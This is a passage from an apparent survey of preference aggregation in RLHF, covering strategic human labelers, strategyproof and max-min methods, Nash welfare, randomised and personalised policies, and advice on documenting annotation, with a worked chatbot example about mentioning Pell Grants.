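Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that when labelers have linear rewards, a single strategic labeler can greatly harm the results of a method designed to maximise average reward. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that affects nobody's reward. This can push the average reward of the resulting policy close to zero, even when a good policy is available. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which applies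 the max-min rule, can also be manipulated.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ labelers, any method that rules out manipulation entirely, so that honesty is always a labeler's best strategy, can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best average reward. Such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two options, and either approach can be bad for nearly everyone.

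Their own method fits a reward vector to each labeler and takes the median of each entry, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. One person's exaggeration hardly moves a median. Under further assumptions, labelers gain little by lying, and the policy approaches the best average as labelers and data increase. But a strongly affected minority hardly moves the median either, so in the Pell Grant case the method would leave the information out.

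*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging labelers instead. Each labeler reports a probability distribution over the answers and pays a charge designed to make honest reporting the best strategy. The proof assumes that labelers weigh this charge against how far the combined opinion is from their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payment schemes are often impractical.

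Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can be safe from manipulation when labels are noise-free, rewards are linear and the model picks each of two responses about as often as a randomly drawn labeler would. Each label then makes the chosen response slightly more likely, so a false label only hurts the person who gives it. The Borda example is different because the developer trains the model to produce only the top-scoring response, and a false label can change which response that is. Strong optimisation against the reward model therefore creates much of the incentive to lie.

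These results show what strategic labelers could achieve, but not how many would try. Contractors who never use the model have little reason to, while users and organisations with an interest in its answers have more.

### Max-min, Nash welfare and mixed policies

A policy can split its probability between responses, which changes the best choice under the fairness rules. The next table uses the original two-type rewards and ignores the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

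| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (best average) | 1.5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| A 46% of the time (best Nash welfare) | 2.42 | 3.63 | 3.02 |
| A 70% of the time (max-min) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| A for type 1, B for type 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.25 |

Max-min raises the worst-off type from 1.5 to 2.9 and lowers the average by about a tenth. Nash welfare falls in between. These figures are averages over many conversations. In any single conversation, the user gets one response or the other, and two people who ask the same question may get different advice.

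Max-min can give a tiny group complete control over the choice. If 1% of people got a reward of 1.00 from A and 1.01 from B, and everyone else got more than 1.01 from both, max-min would choose B no matter how much the other 99% preferred A. A faulty estimate of one small group's rewards could also determine the choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a less drastic rule, which maximises average reward while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. They prove that the result also maximises a weighted average, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The highest floor that everyone can meet gives the max-min solution. When they tested several floors on the Community Alignment annotators, raising the floor lowered the average reward, and a small number of annotators accounted for the drop.

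A floor makes most sense when applied over many prompts together. If the baseline is a coin flip between two responses, favouring either one puts the people who prefer the other below zero, so a floor of zero on a single disputed prompt forces the model to flip the coin. Over many prompts, people can lose on some and make up for it on others.

Neither max-min nor Nash welfare can work from anonymous comparisons with one label per person. Halpern and colleagues explain that an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions, and equality matters only in the second case.

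Developers can also randomise without measuring rewards. A random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives the answer that person would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people always do best by answering honestly under this rule, but that it can lose almost all of the achievable average reward. In the Pell Grant case, it would mention the grant only 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.88 when 1.2 is possible. Nash learning, which has the best worst-case guarantee when each person gives one comparison, randomises only when no response beats or ties all the others.

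Halpern and colleagues also argue that choosing at random among several policies preserves more of the variety in what people want. Strong optimisation can otherwise concentrate a model on a few high-scoring answers and amplify majority views, an effect they call preference collapse. Randomising is useful in creative work but less attractive for questions about medicine or law.

### Giving different people different answers

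The last row of the table has the highest average because nobody has to compromise. The difficulty is learning each person's preferences from only a few comparisons. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards depend on a common set of features. Their method learns these features from all users together, then estimates only a short list of weights for each person or cluster of similar people.

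*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) trains a set of policies to suit different groups without knowing who belongs to which group. It looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal on the comparison data, meaning no alternative satisfies some preferences better without satisfying others worse. The developer must still decide which policy each user gets. Halpern and colleagues list options such as matching a policy to the user's stated preference or showing several answers at once. For the college chatbot, asking whether the student needs financial aid might be enough.

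When annotators disagree because they interpret the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions rather than personalise the model. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Consistency checks would miss this problem, because each annotator may apply their own interpretation consistently.

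Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to keep a single policy: a user's type may be unknown, and a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preference. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Giving each user their own answer also doesn't settle decisions that affect other people, such as how to allocate donated kidneys. Even a heavily personalised model therefore needs an aggregate for its defaults and limits.

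### What a developer can do

Developers should first state which aggregate they want the model to serve. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often explain their annotation choices only partly, only implicitly or not at all. A useful statement would name the population, the aggregation rule, the baseline and the reward scale. For example, a developer might aim to maximise the average reward of expected users, with each user's rewards scaled to the same total over a fixed set of prompts. Others could then check whether the training procedure fits this aim, and could also object to the aim itself.

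The data should record who gave each label, at least under a pseudonym, and any characteristics that are likely to matter and that annotators agree to share. Without this record, a developer cannot fit a reward model to each type of annotator, calibrate each annotator's scale or check who loses from a policy. To measure consistency, the developer should repeat some comparisons in a later session with the options in a different order. A few comparisons should include the baseline and the anchors. If the developer removes inconsistent annotators, it should report how the results change, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that the change can be large.

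To choose which responses to compare, the developer can draw both independently from the reference policy, which keeps the comparison distribution close to the one training starts from. Merging near-copies prevents repetition from deciding the ranking. The developer can then refit the reward model with the responses weighted differently and look for prompts where the top answer changes.

Annotator weights should also match the population that the model will serve. Suppose low-income students make up 20% of a chatbot's users but only 10% of its annotators. The average reward gap for mentioning the grant is then 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.3 among annotators, but 0.4 among users. Counting each low-income annotator's rewards twice and everyone else's 0.89 times corrects the average. Applying the same weights to pooled comparisons corrects only the win rate, which would be 41.5% for the grant reply,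 so it would still lose.

Finally, developers can compute several rankings from the same data. If Borda, majority and the calibrated average all rank the same answer first, the choice of rule makes little difference on that prompt. Where they disagree, someone should read the answers and find out who stands to lose. For a question of style, the broadly acceptable answer is usually good enough. When the losing group could miss out on money or medical care, the developer should measure what is at stake for them before relying on a vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that setting the weights and floors gives a developer considerable power over other people's welfare. Developers who use ordinary RLHF already exercise that power when they choose who labels the data.
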